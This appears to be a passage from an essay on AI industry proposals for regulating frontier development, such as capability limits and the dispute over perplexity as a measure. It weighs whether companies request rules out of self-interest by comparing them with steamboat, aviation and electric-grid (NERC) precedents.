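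On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development of frontier AI. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

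OpenAI and Anthropic haven't agreed on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic published its own figures but objected that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Congress could limit steamboat boilers to 110 pounds per square inch because any engineer could read a pressure gauge. AI has no comparable measure, so a shared limit would depend on inspectors' judgement and on whoever appoints them.

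In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A shared limit could protect a leader from its rivals. But a limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leader first, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal.

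Earlier industries also asked for rules that suited them. Western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspection, and aircraft makers wanted federal safety rules until some of those rules deterred customers. The utilities behind NERC are the closest match to AI developers, because they feared that growing competition would end voluntary cooperation. AI developers have the same fear, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

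Those precedents suggest that a request for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested, and that a better test is whether a company still supports the rules when they begin to cost it money. Asking may also achieve little by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that industry and government might soon agree on a new body, but by early December Congress had not created one. NERC asked Congress for enforceable rules for years and got them only after the 2003 blackout.
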